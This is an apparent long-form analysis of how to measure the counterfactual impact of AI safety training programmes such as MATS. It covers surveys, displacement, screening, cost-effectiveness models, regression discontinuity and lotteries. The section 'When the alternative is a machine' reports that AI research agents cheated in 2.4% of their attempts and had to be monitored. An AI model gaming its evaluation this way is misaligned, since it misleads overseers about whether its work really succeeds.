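Asya also reports two surveys that her team at Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023. In the second, 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, listed the four greatest influences on their careers without being given any options. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 60% named something that the team was funding. The most common answers were university groups (25%) and the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (20%). Only six people named MATS.

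The low figure for MATS means little, because the survey mostly captured what had influenced people between 2020 and 2022, when MATS was new and small. The 60% figure has problems too, which Asya acknowledges. Some respondents came through the organisations whose influence the team wanted to measure, and all of them knew which funder was asking. A more serious problem is that the survey covered people already in the field or close to it, so it could show which routes they had taken, but not how many others joined the same university groups and then went into other careers.

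Asking people what influenced them can also give several influences full credit for the same career, as Hobbhahn's fuller account of how he founded Apollo shows. He had been doing safety research on the side in 2022 with a personal grant, and joined MATS in early 2023. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* he credits MATS with giving him time to develop a research agenda and find his first colleagues. He also credits the grant, the people who urged him to try, and the philanthropists who provided the starting capital. If Apollo needed all four, each can correctly claim that Apollo would not exist without them, and adding up their impact reports would count it four times. His case also shows that a programme can matter a great deal to someone already in the field, which a count of new entrants would miss.

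People are not very consistent judges of what mattered to their careers, even when they think about the question professionally. Kidd went through MATS before he ran it. When Asya asked him what had mattered most, he ranked his university's effective altruism group first, a book on existential risk second and a workshop in Berkeley third. He ranked the MATS reading group fifth and its research phase seventh, although he also says that the research phase kicked off his career.

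### What programmes publish

In her audit, Thomas-Walters used AI tools to search the public claims of 17 programmes and then checked every figure against the live page. The programmes included MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship.

| Practice | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants | 0 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
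| Published a full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Fixed its outcome measures before a cohort ran | 0 |
| Published caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned what participants would have done without it relied on the participants' own answers. According to the audit, one of the 17 programmes, AI Safety Camp, has a published external assessment.

Only the first row matters here, because the others are about reporting. Even a perfectly documented survey with a 100% response rate would not show what alumni would have done without the programme. The missing comparison, between alumni and rejected applicants, would not be very hard to make, because these programmes reject most applicants and hold applicants' scores and contact details.

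Kidd replied that public documents give an incomplete picture. He wrote that Coefficient Giving had probably investigated its other large grantees as closely as it had MATS. This unpublished work might be better than an independent study, he argued, because the funder employs most of the field's experienced grantmakers and because judging a programme's impact takes detailed knowledge of AI safety research. Another commenter objected that a grantmaker's job is to find the best available grants, which it can do well without measuring what a programme caused. Kidd then agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be preferable, and said he would fund one himself if he did not have an obvious conflict of interest.

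The unpublished investigations may well be good, and they are a reason to think that the funder has not been giving money without scrutiny. But outsiders can't tell whether they included a comparison group, and until someone publishes them, they can't settle a disagreement about whether alumni would have done the same work without the programme.

ML4Good was not among the 17 programmes. Its staff published an assessment in response to the audit, and they say it would do well on most of the table, caveats included. But they had not decided on their measures before running the bootcamps, and like everyone else they had no comparison group.

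### Would someone else have taken the post?

The second condition has received much less attention, partly because a programme can't investigate it by asking its own alumni and would have to ask employers. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that came close to doing so, 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer had hired someone it was not otherwise considering. This doesn't show whether the employers' other candidates would have been just as good.

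The number of people looking for these jobs gives some reason to worry. Weronika Żurek, who in spring 2026 reviewed three years of writing about hiring in AI safety, expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research fellowships this year. That is at least half of everyone now working full-time in the field, which Kidd estimates at 2,000 to 4,000 people. Fewer than that will be looking for jobs, since about a fifth of the fellows Clay tracked had done more than one fellowship, and some graduates will return to degrees. Żurek also says that she was only four months into the field and relied heavily on material from Kidd and MATS. But even if her estimate is twice the true number, graduates will probably still far outnumber new junior research posts.

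Żurek says it is hard to hire senior researchers who can supervise others, research managers, information security specialists, heads of operations, and people who understand both the technology and how governments work. Grantmakers are scarce too, with perhaps 30 to 60 working on AI safety worldwide. Openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but employers consider almost none of them suitable. The fellowships mostly train junior researchers and select for research skills, so they send most people towards the jobs where employers can most easily find a good second choice.

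MATS reached a similar view after John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders on its behalf in the last quarter of 2025. They told him that technical organisations were held back mainly by a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors, even where there was money to hire. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so employers became extremely selective and wanted people who could work with little supervision from the start.

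Displacement is more likely when supervision is limited. If a team's only senior researcher can supervise three juniors, the team will have three juniors whether 30 people apply or 300. Another typical graduate changes who gets the third place but doesn't create a fourth. A programme can still add something if its graduates need less supervision, can soon supervise others, or start their own organisations. A placement rate doesn't measure these effects on what alumni can do.

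A junior hire may do more than displace another applicant, because 300 applicants won't all be equally good. If the runner-up would have done 70% as much useful work as the person hired, the field gains the other 30%. Żurek also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite very low acceptance rates. Their selectors evidently don't think the next person on the list is just as good, though they may be wrong.

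An alumnus's effect on the field also depends on the type of employer. If a safety organisation had hired its second choice instead, that person would probably have worked on AI safety as well. A university department's second choice might have studied something unrelated, and a ministry's might never have thought about AI. An alumnus who gets a university or ministry job over an equally able candidate can therefore add a person to AI safety, even though the employer gains nothing.

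Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, each time they fill a post, who the other finalists were and what they would have done without the person they chose. Data on how long posts stay vacant and what share of them employers have to readvertise would also help. All of this would be inexpensive to collect, but no single programme has much reason to do so, because the data would mostly describe the labour market and could only make the programme's own placement rate look worse.

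### Screening people for employers

One objection to this way of counting is that it treats selection as worthless. If MATS only selects people who would have succeeded anyway, it adds nobody to the field, but it still shows employers who the strong candidates are. When a reader raised this point, Thomas-Walters accepted that screening is a real service, even if it causes no extra placements.

Employers told MATS in Teichman's interviews that the strongest signal in hiring was having worked with someone directly or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. This counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellowship provides months of such contact, and an organisation that can't spare the time to manage a bad hire will try hard to avoid one.

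If screening is most of what employers get, though, there might be less expensive ways to provide it. Some employers asked for four-week work trials, which would let a programme assess four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Others wanted longer trials because they thought three months was too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Several saw value in a standard written evaluation from each fellow's mentor, which would add almost nothing to the cost of an existing programme.

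Screening also makes placement rates harder to interpret. Once employers rely on references from fellowship mentors, equally good people who didn't do a fellowship find it harder to get hired. A comparison of alumni with rejected applicants would include this advantage in the programme's effect. The advantage would be real for the alumni, but the field would have the same number of researchers as before.

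### When the alternative is a machine

If a programme's trainee weren't available for a piece of junior research work, the next candidate may now be an AI rather than another person. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults in language models, such as flattering the user, lying under pressure, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways of retraining a small model, tested them and shared their results. A separate program scored each attempt on several benchmarks and rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at other tasks.

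Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average), each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing time for training, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. The agents did no better or worse when given a human idea to start from.

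Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans submitted one idea and could not test or improve it, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. The method also works only where someone has already built a good benchmark, which excludes much of alignment research. The agents also needed monitoring, because 2.4% of their attempts involved cheating.

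Chen and colleagues automated a kind of work that makes up a large part of what junior researchers do (trying many variations on a known method and keeping what scores best). They did not study hiring, but the employers Teichman interviewed were already expecting such automation. These employers still strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but within two to five years they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with the judgement to choose problems and direct AI systems. They had also noticed that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors, who tended to accept bad code. These forecasts deserve some caution, because MATS has not formally checked how well its previous round of interviews, in 2024, predicted demand.

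If the employers are right, the counterfactual effect of a programme that trains people to run experiments will shrink, even if its placement rate does not fall. People are still needed to decide which faults matter, build the benchmarks and check for cheating. Chen did this study as a fellow in Anthropic's programme, so at least one recent fellow contributed by building the automated researchers.

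### A model full of guesses

Programmes and funders have to make decisions before anyone has measured these things, and one way to do that is to write down their guesses. The most elaborate public attempt is *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

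Other kinds of work count for more or less than this. The Center values a professor at ten scientists and an engineer or PhD student at a tenth of one. For each participant, it multiplies the following together and adds up the result over 60 years:

type of researcher × ability × hours worked × relevance of the topic × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI

It makes this calculation twice, once with the programme and once without, and defines the benefit as the difference. This definition includes the counterfactual, which most programmes' definitions do not. But the second calculation still needs a source for its figures.

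In the Center for AI Safety's simplest example, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 researchers. Afterwards each has a 1% chance of spending a 60-year career on adversarial robustness, and without the programme none would do anything relevant. The benefit is 100 × 0.01 × 60, or 60 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). If each researcher would have had a 0.5% chance of that career without the programme, the benefit falls to 30.

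The calculations for real programmes work the same way but include more factors. For a prize competition on detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model, the Center gave the topic a relevance of 10. It guessed that half of the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered would have been working on trojans anyway and the other half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, which gives an average relevance of 5.05. It also guessed that the competition shifted 2% of their later research towards trojans, which raised the average to 5.15. Practically all of the competition's lasting benefit comes from that increase of 0.1.

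Small guesses can have large consequences when they apply to many people. These are some of the results that the Center gives in its introduction to the models:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan detection prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
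| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social event had roughly 350 guests and cost about $15 a head. The Center for AI Safety counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as a participant. It valued each of them at about 0.4 QARYs on average, mostly because it assumed the event would very slightly shift what they studied for the rest of their careers. No one observed this shift, so although parties may be an excellent way to promote safety research, this one may have had no benefit.

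The Center itself describes most of its assumptions as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought", and shows that switching between two plausible views about which research matters can change the result more than a thousandfold. The models are mainly useful for finding where people disagree.

One of those disagreements is about the value of acceleration, meaning bringing someone's career in the field forward. The Center for AI Safety values research done a year from now at 20% less than research done today, because joining a small field early can shape how it grows. On that assumption, starting nine months earlier adds about 15% of a career's value, so one person who changes direction is worth about six and a half who arrive nine months early. Counting every year of a 30-year career equally gives 40 instead. The Center says that others would put more weight on later research,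 when there will be more advanced AI systems to study, and for them acceleration is worth much less or nothing.

The Center's formula compares what participants do with and without the programme, but it leaves out displacement, the effect on people who would otherwise have got the same jobs. A student who becomes a professor counts as ten scientists, even if the university would otherwise have hired someone equally interested in safety. Displacement hardly matters for conference events, because most of the guests already have jobs, but it could remove most of the benefit of a fellowship that trains people to compete for a limited number of safety posts.

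In a July 2023 footnote, the Center for AI Safety admitted that asking practitioners how far participants' research had shifted was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". It recommended comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. Three years later, Thomas-Walters could not find a programme that had published such a comparison.

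## What kind of study could show that a programme works?

To measure a programme's counterfactual effect, a researcher needs a comparison group whose careers indicate what the alumni would have done without it. Study designs differ mainly in where this group comes from. Its members should resemble the alumni in everything else that affects a career, including things that application forms don't record, such as how much someone wants the work.

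An alumni survey covers only people who took the programme, so it can't compare them with people who didn't. A before-and-after count compares alumni with themselves at an earlier date, so it can't separate the programme's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in between. For BlueDot's 2022 students, that included the release of ChatGPT.

A *difference-in-differences* study improves on this by following a second group over the same period and subtracting its change. Suppose the share of people working on AI safety rises from 10% to 50% among alumni, and from 10% to 25% among similar people who did not take part. The before-and-after gain for alumni is 40 percentage points, and subtracting the other group's gain of 15 leaves 25. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the programme. That is doubtful for a fellowship, because people tend to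 apply when they have just decided to change careers.

Thomas-Walters found one study of roughly this kind in effective altruism. In this 2024 survey, Fodor and Tidmarsh compared people who attended EAGx events, the movement's local conferences, with people who did not. Thomas-Walters notes that they could have made a better comparison by using the conferences' admissions process, but did not.

A *matched comparison* pairs each alumnus with a non-participant of the same age, education and experience. Matching accounts only for differences the researcher can see. If two engineers have identical CVs and only one applied to a fellowship, whatever made her apply may also explain her later career.

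### People who turned down a place

One way to match people on motivation is to compare participants with people who were accepted but didn't go. The sociologist Doug McAdam did this for Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights project in Mississippi. He had come across the original application forms, including many from accepted applicants who stayed at home. In an interview with Gibson (2010), *The Problem of Solo Civic Engagement*, he said that the two groups' lives had gone in very different directions, largely because of what happened in Mississippi.

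A 2008 summary of Doug McAdam's paper *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989) lists 212 volunteers and 118 no-shows. Their application forms showed that the two groups had been similar in many ways beforehand. In the long term, the volunteers were more active in politics and more likely to belong to political organisations. They also earned less, partly because they had looked for work in activism, and more of them divorced.

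The groups were not quite alike, though. Milan's *Activism and social linkages* quotes a passage from McAdam's 1988 book in which McAdam writes that the volunteers were hardly more committed than the no-shows but had closer ties to the project. He also found that the volunteers who stayed active longest had continuing ties to other activists. If such ties keep people active, the volunteers might have stayed active longer than the no-shows even without going to Mississippi.

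McAdam later made the same kind of comparison for Teach For America (TFA), which places recent graduates as teachers in poor American communities for two years. Its founder, Wendy Kopp, had read his book and expected TFA to have a similar effect. According to Viadero (2010), McAdam and Brandt surveyed everyone who took part between 1993 and 1998 and found that those who completed the two years voted less, gave less to charity and did less civic work than people who had turned down a place.

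McAdam told Gibson that all the groups were still far more active than other people their age. About 20% of graduates had ended the programme disillusioned, and when he left them out, the remaining graduates were indistinguishable from those who had declined to take part. But that comparison isn't fair, because he couldn't also leave out the decliners who would have become disillusioned if they had taught.

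Comparing alumni with people who turned down a place can bias the result in either direction, depending on why those people declined. Some people who decline a MATS place may already have a job in AI safety, and comparing alumni with them would make MATS look useless or even harmful. Others decline because they have lost interest, and a comparison with them would make the programme look more effective than it is.

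McAdam suspects that the two programmes had different effects because the Freedom Summer volunteers lived and worked together, while many TFA teachers struggled alone. If he is right, a residential bootcamp should have a more lasting effect than a remote project, but two programmes 30 years apart are very little evidence for this.

### Near-miss applicants

Rejected applicants are a useful comparison group because they did not choose to stay out of the programme. The best ones to compare with participants are the near-misses, who scored just below the admission line. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used near-misses to study a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. Reviewers score the proposals, and everyone above a strict threshold gets the money. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with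 the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in other research funding than the narrow losers. The grant had improved their careers, but Bol and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in how much they published or how often others cited them.

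The same could easily happen with an AI safety fellowship whose name employers trust, and the fellowship would look successful in a study that counted only jobs. Researchers should therefore also measure the quality of people's work, preferably using judges who don't know who attended.

The Dutch results also show a problem with using rejected applicants as a comparison group. Part of the gap arose because some of the losers stopped applying. A quarter of the near-losers who applied for a mid-career grant won one. If near-losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at that same rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, so discouragement accounts for perhaps a third of the gap. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports the same advantage for early winners across several funders and countries.

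Someone who narrowly misses a place at MATS may decide that AI safety is not for her. Comparing her with an alumna would count her discouragement as a benefit of MATS, even though MATS caused it by rejecting her. The comparison can also understate the benefit, since some rejected applicants try harder and others get into a different fellowship. A near-miss comparison measures the effect of being admitted rather than rejected when other programmes are available. This is useful to an applicant, but a funder deciding whether the programme should exist needs a slightly different comparison, between outcomes with the programme and outcomes without it.

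### Regression discontinuity

Near-miss applicants still scored lower than the people who got in. Suppose a programme admits everyone with at least 70 points, and a researcher compares people who scored 60 to 70 with people who scored 70 to 80. The groups are about ten points apart on average. If, even without the programme, each extra point goes with a one-percentage-point higher chance of working in the field, a programme that has no effect will seem to raise that chance by about ten percentage points.

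Regression discontinuity corrects for this slope. The researcher plots each applicant's outcome against their score, fits one line to the people below the cut-off and another to those above it, and measures the gap between the two lines at the cut-off itself:

effect at the cut-off = lim E[*Y* | *S* = *c* + *h*] − lim E[*Y* | *S* = *c* − *h*], as *h* shrinks to 0

Here *Y* is the outcome (for example, 1 if someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision and 0 otherwise), *S* is the score, *c* is the cut-off, *h* is a small distance from the cut-off and E means the average. The formula subtracts the average outcome just below the cut-off from the average outcome just above it.

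Programmes rarely follow their scores exactly, and some people turn down their offers. The researcher then divides the gap in outcomes by the gap in participation:

effect of taking part = jump in the outcome at the cut-off ÷ jump in participation at the cut-off

In *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (2015), Dobbie and Fryer used this version to study people who applied to TFA in 2007, the year TFA began combining interview marks into a single score. Staff reviewed borderline applications a second time, and about a fifth of the people they selected declined, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of completing the two years by only about 36 percentage points. Dobbie and Fryer estimate that taking part made people 36.5 points more likely to work in a school a year after their service, which corresponds to a jump of only about 13 points at the cut-off.

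The method depends on three assumptions, and Dobbie and Fryer could at least partly test each of them.

First, nobody can choose which side of the pass mark an applicant falls on. If interviewers knew the pass mark, they might raise the score of a candidate they liked to get them over it. Teach For America's interviewers gave their scores months before anyone knew how many places there would be, and Dobbie and Fryer found no suspicious cluster of applicants just above the pass mark.

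Second, nothing else that affects careers changes at the line. Applicants on either side of it were alike in sex, race and family poverty, though those just above had somewhat lower college grades and higher marks for critical thinking. Researchers who check many characteristics will usually find one or two such differences by chance.

Third, the researcher has to reach people on both sides of the cut-off equally well. Only 31.2% of the 2007 applicants answered the survey, and alumni answered more often than non-alumni (39.8% compared with 26.6%), but the response rate did not jump at the cut-off. Non-response that could make an alumni survey unreliable can do less harm here, as long as people just above and just below the cut-off ignore the survey equally often and for similar reasons.

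Even if all three assumptions hold, the result applies only to the marginal entrant, the person who barely got in. It shows what a programme would gain by admitting ten more people like her. Applying it to the best person in the cohort requires assuming that the programme affects both equally.

### What Teach For America did to people's beliefs

Teach For America is the closest precedent for studying whether training leaves people with lasting aims, because it wants alumni to remain dedicated to ending educational inequality after they stop teaching. Dobbie and Fryer asked accepted and rejected applicants the same questions about this. A year after their service, alumni were 35.5 percentage points more likely to believe that the achievement gap between richer and poorer children is solvable, and 43.3 points more likely to work in education. Their political views and their wish to work in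 education in the future had not measurably changed.

Dobbie and Fryer found similar effects among people who had applied up to four years earlier, but that evidence is weaker. TFA had no single cut-off in those years and admitted anyone whose marks fitted one of six patterns, such as top marks for perseverance and organisation with acceptable marks elsewhere. To use these patterns, Dobbie and Fryer had to assume that fitting one affected people's later lives only by getting them into TFA. Applicants who fitted a pattern were also about ten percentage points more likely to answer the survey.

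Dobbie and Fryer's estimates are large and in places hard to believe. Among respondents below the cut-off, 53% strongly disagreed that a teacher can do very little to ensure most students achieve at a high level. Dobbie and Fryer estimate that taking part raised this share by 65 percentage points, which would bring it to 118%. The two figures describe slightly different groups, so a total above 100% is not strictly an error, but it shows how imprecise such an estimate can be with about 2,300 respondents.

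Alumni may also have given answers that reflected well on TFA, and nobody can separate the effect of TFA from the effect of being a teacher. A study of an AI safety fellowship would have the same problem if it found that alumni still cared about the field's aims five years later. They might care because of the fellowship, or because their colleagues and salaries had kept them focused on AI risk since.

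Two studies of TFA reached opposite results on voting. McAdam and Brandt found that people who completed the programme voted less than people who turned it down. *Civilian national service programs can powerfully increase youth voter turnout* describes a regression discontinuity study of TFA applicants that used public voting records instead of a survey. It found that turnout was 5.7 to 8.6 percentage points higher among people who had served than among similar people who had not. Both studies could be right, since they covered different years. But the second is more credible on whether TFA raises turnout, because people who chose to turn down a place are a poor comparison group for those who taught. An AI safety programme that used a poor comparison group for its alumni could also get the direction of its effect wrong.

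### How many people a study needs

Suppose near-miss applicants have a 45% chance of working in the field 18 months later, and admission raises this to 60%. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that they would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five, and a 5% significance level, which means that they would report an effect only one time in 20 if there were none. In a simple trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

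*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.45 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.40] ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

A slightly more exact formula gives 173, so a trial would need about 175 people per group.

Regression discontinuity needs about four times as many people, or about 700 on each side of the cut-off. It relies on the end of a fitted line, where the line is least certain. If scores are evenly spread, the variance there is four times that of a plain average of the same people. If a fifth of the people offered a place decline it, the 700 becomes about 1,100. The factor of four falls to just under three if scores cluster around the cut-off in a bell curve, and rises to nine if the researcher fits a curve to each side, as Dobbie and Fryer did.

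The table gives the smallest rise from 45% that a study would detect four times out of five. The figures for the smallest groups are rough.

| People admitted, with as many near-misses | Simple comparison | Regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46 points | No possible rise is large enough |
| 30 | 33 points | 53 points |
| 60 | 25 points | 43 points |
| 120 | 18 points | 33 points |
| 700 | 7 points | 15 points |

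The first four rows cover the usual cohort sizes of LASR Labs, ARENA and MATS, so a study of a single cohort could detect only an enormous effect. ARENA currently runs about three rounds a year and would need 23 rounds, or nearly eight years, to reach 700 people.

Small studies can also mislead people who want a simple yes or no. Suppose a researcher compares 60 alumni with 60 near-miss applicants and finds the expected 60% and 45%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points, so the result is not statistically significant. The programme may have done anything from slight harm to a great deal of good, with good much more likely, but a careless reader would conclude that it had failed. In the discussion under Thomas-Walters's audit, one commenter worried that someone would run a study too small to detect a realistic effect and declare the programme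 useless. Another replied that showing a programme has no worthwhile effect requires a separate test, and that even imprecise results can improve a decision.

### Pooling programmes

A study could get enough people by combining cohorts and programmes, as Thomas-Walters recommends. No single programme has enough, but the field as a whole does if Żurek's estimate of this year's graduates is roughly right.

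In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017) show how to pool cohorts. They studied Start-Up Chile, a government scheme that gives new companies about $40,000 and six months of office space. Each cohort had its own ranking and number of places, so they subtracted the cut-off rank from each company's rank. A company that missed the cut-off by three ranks in 2011 then counted the same as one that missed it by three ranks in 2013. This let them combine seven cohorts with 3,258 applicants, of whom 616 took part.

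The study found no evidence that the money and office space helped companies raise funds, grow or survive. About 20 companies in each later cohort also won a place in a small "entrepreneurship school", with monthly meetings with advisers and introductions to useful people. The school did seem to help. For companies near its cut-off, average capital raised went from about $37,000 to $112,000, and the average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8.

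Kidd similarly asks how junior researchers would do with a grant but no mentor. The Chilean result suggests that the grant alone might achieve little, but it is weak evidence even about Chile. Crossing the main cut-off raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 17 percentage points, because officials often departed from the ranking and some companies declined. The study therefore needed a sample about 36 times as large as it would have if the cut-off had fully decided who took part, so Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee could easily have missed a useful effect of the money. Their result for the school comes from 276 competitors, only 59 of whom got in. Leatherbee was also on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research.

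Pooling different AI safety programmes would be harder than pooling cohorts of a single programme. It would give an average effect, which might combine a useful fellowship with a useless course. Programmes also share applicants. Someone who narrowly misses ARENA may get into SPAR a month later and appear in the data as both a rejected applicant and a graduate. Researchers would have to follow people across programmes and decide in advance how to count them.

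### Drawing lots

A lottery avoids most of these difficulties. The programme picks twice as many suitable applicants as it has places and draws the winners at random. The winners and losers then differ only by luck, even in things nobody has measured, so comparing their average outcomes is enough. The result also applies to everyone in the draw, not just to people near a cut-off.

A lottery can reject the best applicant, which one commenter on the audit called "ethically a bit savage and unfair", especially at a critical point in someone's career. Another answered that if a programme cannot really tell its good applicants apart, its existing ranking is largely a lottery too, and an open lottery would at least be honest. A programme could give applicants who lose the draw a certificate stating that they had qualified.

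A lottery for only the last few places would be easier to accept. The programme would admit its clear favourites and reject the clearly unsuitable as usual, then draw lots among the rest. This would provide no evidence about the best fellows, but it would measure the effect on borderline applicants, as regression discontinuity does, with about a quarter as many people in the comparison. Start-Up Chile already does this on a very small scale by ranking tied companies at random.

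### The dispute over what is feasible

Kidd doubts that a lottery would be worth it for MATS. Because he expects artificial general intelligence soon, he thinks every cohort matters and having slightly worse fellows could do real damage. Mentors, whom he calls the programme's main client, also choose the fellows, with MATS staff only helping. They are scarce and unpaid, and they want to work only with the best. The outcomes that matter most to him, such as new organisations and leading research posts, take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long wait.

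He also asked what anyone would do differently with the results. He suggested they might help funders choose between fellowships and other projects, and help staff like him choose what to work on. The commenter who had suggested a randomised round thought it would be more useful for improving MATS itself, because it could show which outcomes the programme changes.

Kidd's objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they have much less force against a study of past applicants, as Thomas-Walters pointed out in reply. Such a study would not require mentors to take fellows they did not choose, and it would not make any cohort worse. MATS would not have to wait for results either, because everyone it accepted or rejected before 2025 has already had more than 18 months to find a job.

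The study could also be cheap, because researchers can look up most people's jobs and publications online. One commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to answer a survey. Paying 700 of them would cost $35,000, a little more than the stipends of two MATS fellows in summer 2026.

Mentor selection is the harder problem for a retrospective study, because MATS has no single cut-off. If 30 mentors each rank their own applicants, there are 30 cut-offs with only a few people near each. A researcher could measure how far each applicant was from a mentor's last accepted fellow and then pool the results, as Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee did with cohorts. But a mentor may reject a strong applicant who wants to work on something else, and another mentor may then accept her. If mentors did not keep full rankings, a researcher could only make a looser comparison between fellows and finalists.

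An employee of ML4Good said that its bootcamps sometimes admit everyone who meets a fixed standard, even if this leaves places empty. Researchers can still use this standard as a cut-off. But assessors know what the standard is and could raise a favoured applicant's score to meet it, so the researchers would have to check for a cluster of scores just above the cut-off.

Nor does the method require scores that predict performance well, which they may not do. It only requires that they decided who got in.

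### The best person in the cohort

The ML4Good employee mainly objected that a study of applicants just above and below the cutoff would leave out the participants who matter most to the programme. He finds the fifteenth-best candidate about as good as the sixteenth, so comparing those two is fair. But he thinks the three best participants often achieve more than the other twelve put together. ML4Good runs its bootcamps mostly for those three, and no narrowly rejected applicant is comparable to them.

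Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. A fellowship may therefore make the biggest difference to applicants near the cutoff, even if they achieve less than the best ones. She agreed that a discontinuity study cannot show whether a programme should exist. It can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60.

She considers only whether the best people enter the field, but a programme can also make them better or faster at research. Suppose one fellow in a cohort of 60 will achieve as much as the other 59 combined, and would have entered the field anyway. If the fellowship makes that fellow 10% more productive, it adds about as much as six ordinary fellows would. If it also raises the other 59 fellows' chance of entering the field by 15 percentage points, it brings in about nine more people. The two effects are of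 similar size, but a near-miss study would detect only the effect on entry.

Nobody has measured a programme's effect on its strongest applicants. A lottery that included them could measure it in principle, but if results depend on one person in 60, the outcome of even a large trial might depend on which group that person was assigned to. For these applicants, detailed case histories may be more informative than any average, provided that someone other than the programme chooses the cases.

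### Registering the plan and getting consent

A programme running a retrospective study could still try several definitions of success and publish only the most flattering result, or run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was good. Thomas-Walters recommends writing down the outcome definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data, and posting them publicly with a date. The person who decides whether each job counts as AI safety work should not know which applicants got in.

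Registration prevents a programme from changing the question later, but a programme can still look at its data first and then decide not to register. A funder could prevent that by requiring all its grantees to take part, which would also provide the sample size needed for a pooled study. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering an internal project to set clearer standards for how grantees track outcomes.

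Programmes would also need a legal basis for using the scores, because applicants supplied their details to get a place, not to take part in research on careers. Thomas-Walters thinks a programme should either ask past applicants to consent to the research or write a formal assessment of why its interest in the research justifies using the data without their consent. In both cases, researchers should work with data that has names removed and publish nothing about individuals.

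Asking people for fresh consent would bring back the problem of non-response, because those who have left the field may ignore the request. For future rounds, Thomas-Walters suggests a consent checkbox on the application form, so that people would answer before they knew whether they had got in and before their careers diverged.

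## Can selectors tell in advance who will do the intended work?

A programme may not work if its admission scores predict nothing, although regression discontinuity still would. If a fellowship mostly picks people and changes them little, its results depend on how well its selectors choose. They have to judge whether an applicant will be good at the work and whether she will still want to do it in five years.

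When places are scarce, even modestly accurate predictions can greatly improve selection. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people apply for 100 places and that 200 of the applicants would go on to do the intended work. Drawing names at random would admit about 20 of those 200. Selecting by scores that have a correlation of 0.3 with later work (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) would admit about 37. A correlation of 0.5 would raise that to about 52, though nearly half of those admitted would still not do the intended work.

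### How MATS chooses its fellows

The most detailed evidence comes from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of the programme's admissions dated May 10, 2026. They appear in the same unsigned web document as the 2025 alumni survey results, and whether MATS endorses it is unconfirmed. Its methods notes refer to an instruction file of the kind that Anthropic's coding assistant uses, so an AI probably did much of the work. Some of the summaries contradict the tables beneath them, and the tables are safer to rely on.

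About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, the first round in which MATS reviewed all applications centrally. In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. In the second stage, a language model graded the remaining applications. In the empirical track, the largest, it used this formula:

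composite score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The formula counted research skills in full only if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to her preferred mentors, and at 60% if it was distant. Technical execution combined machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. The formula did not include motive, which MATS measured separately.

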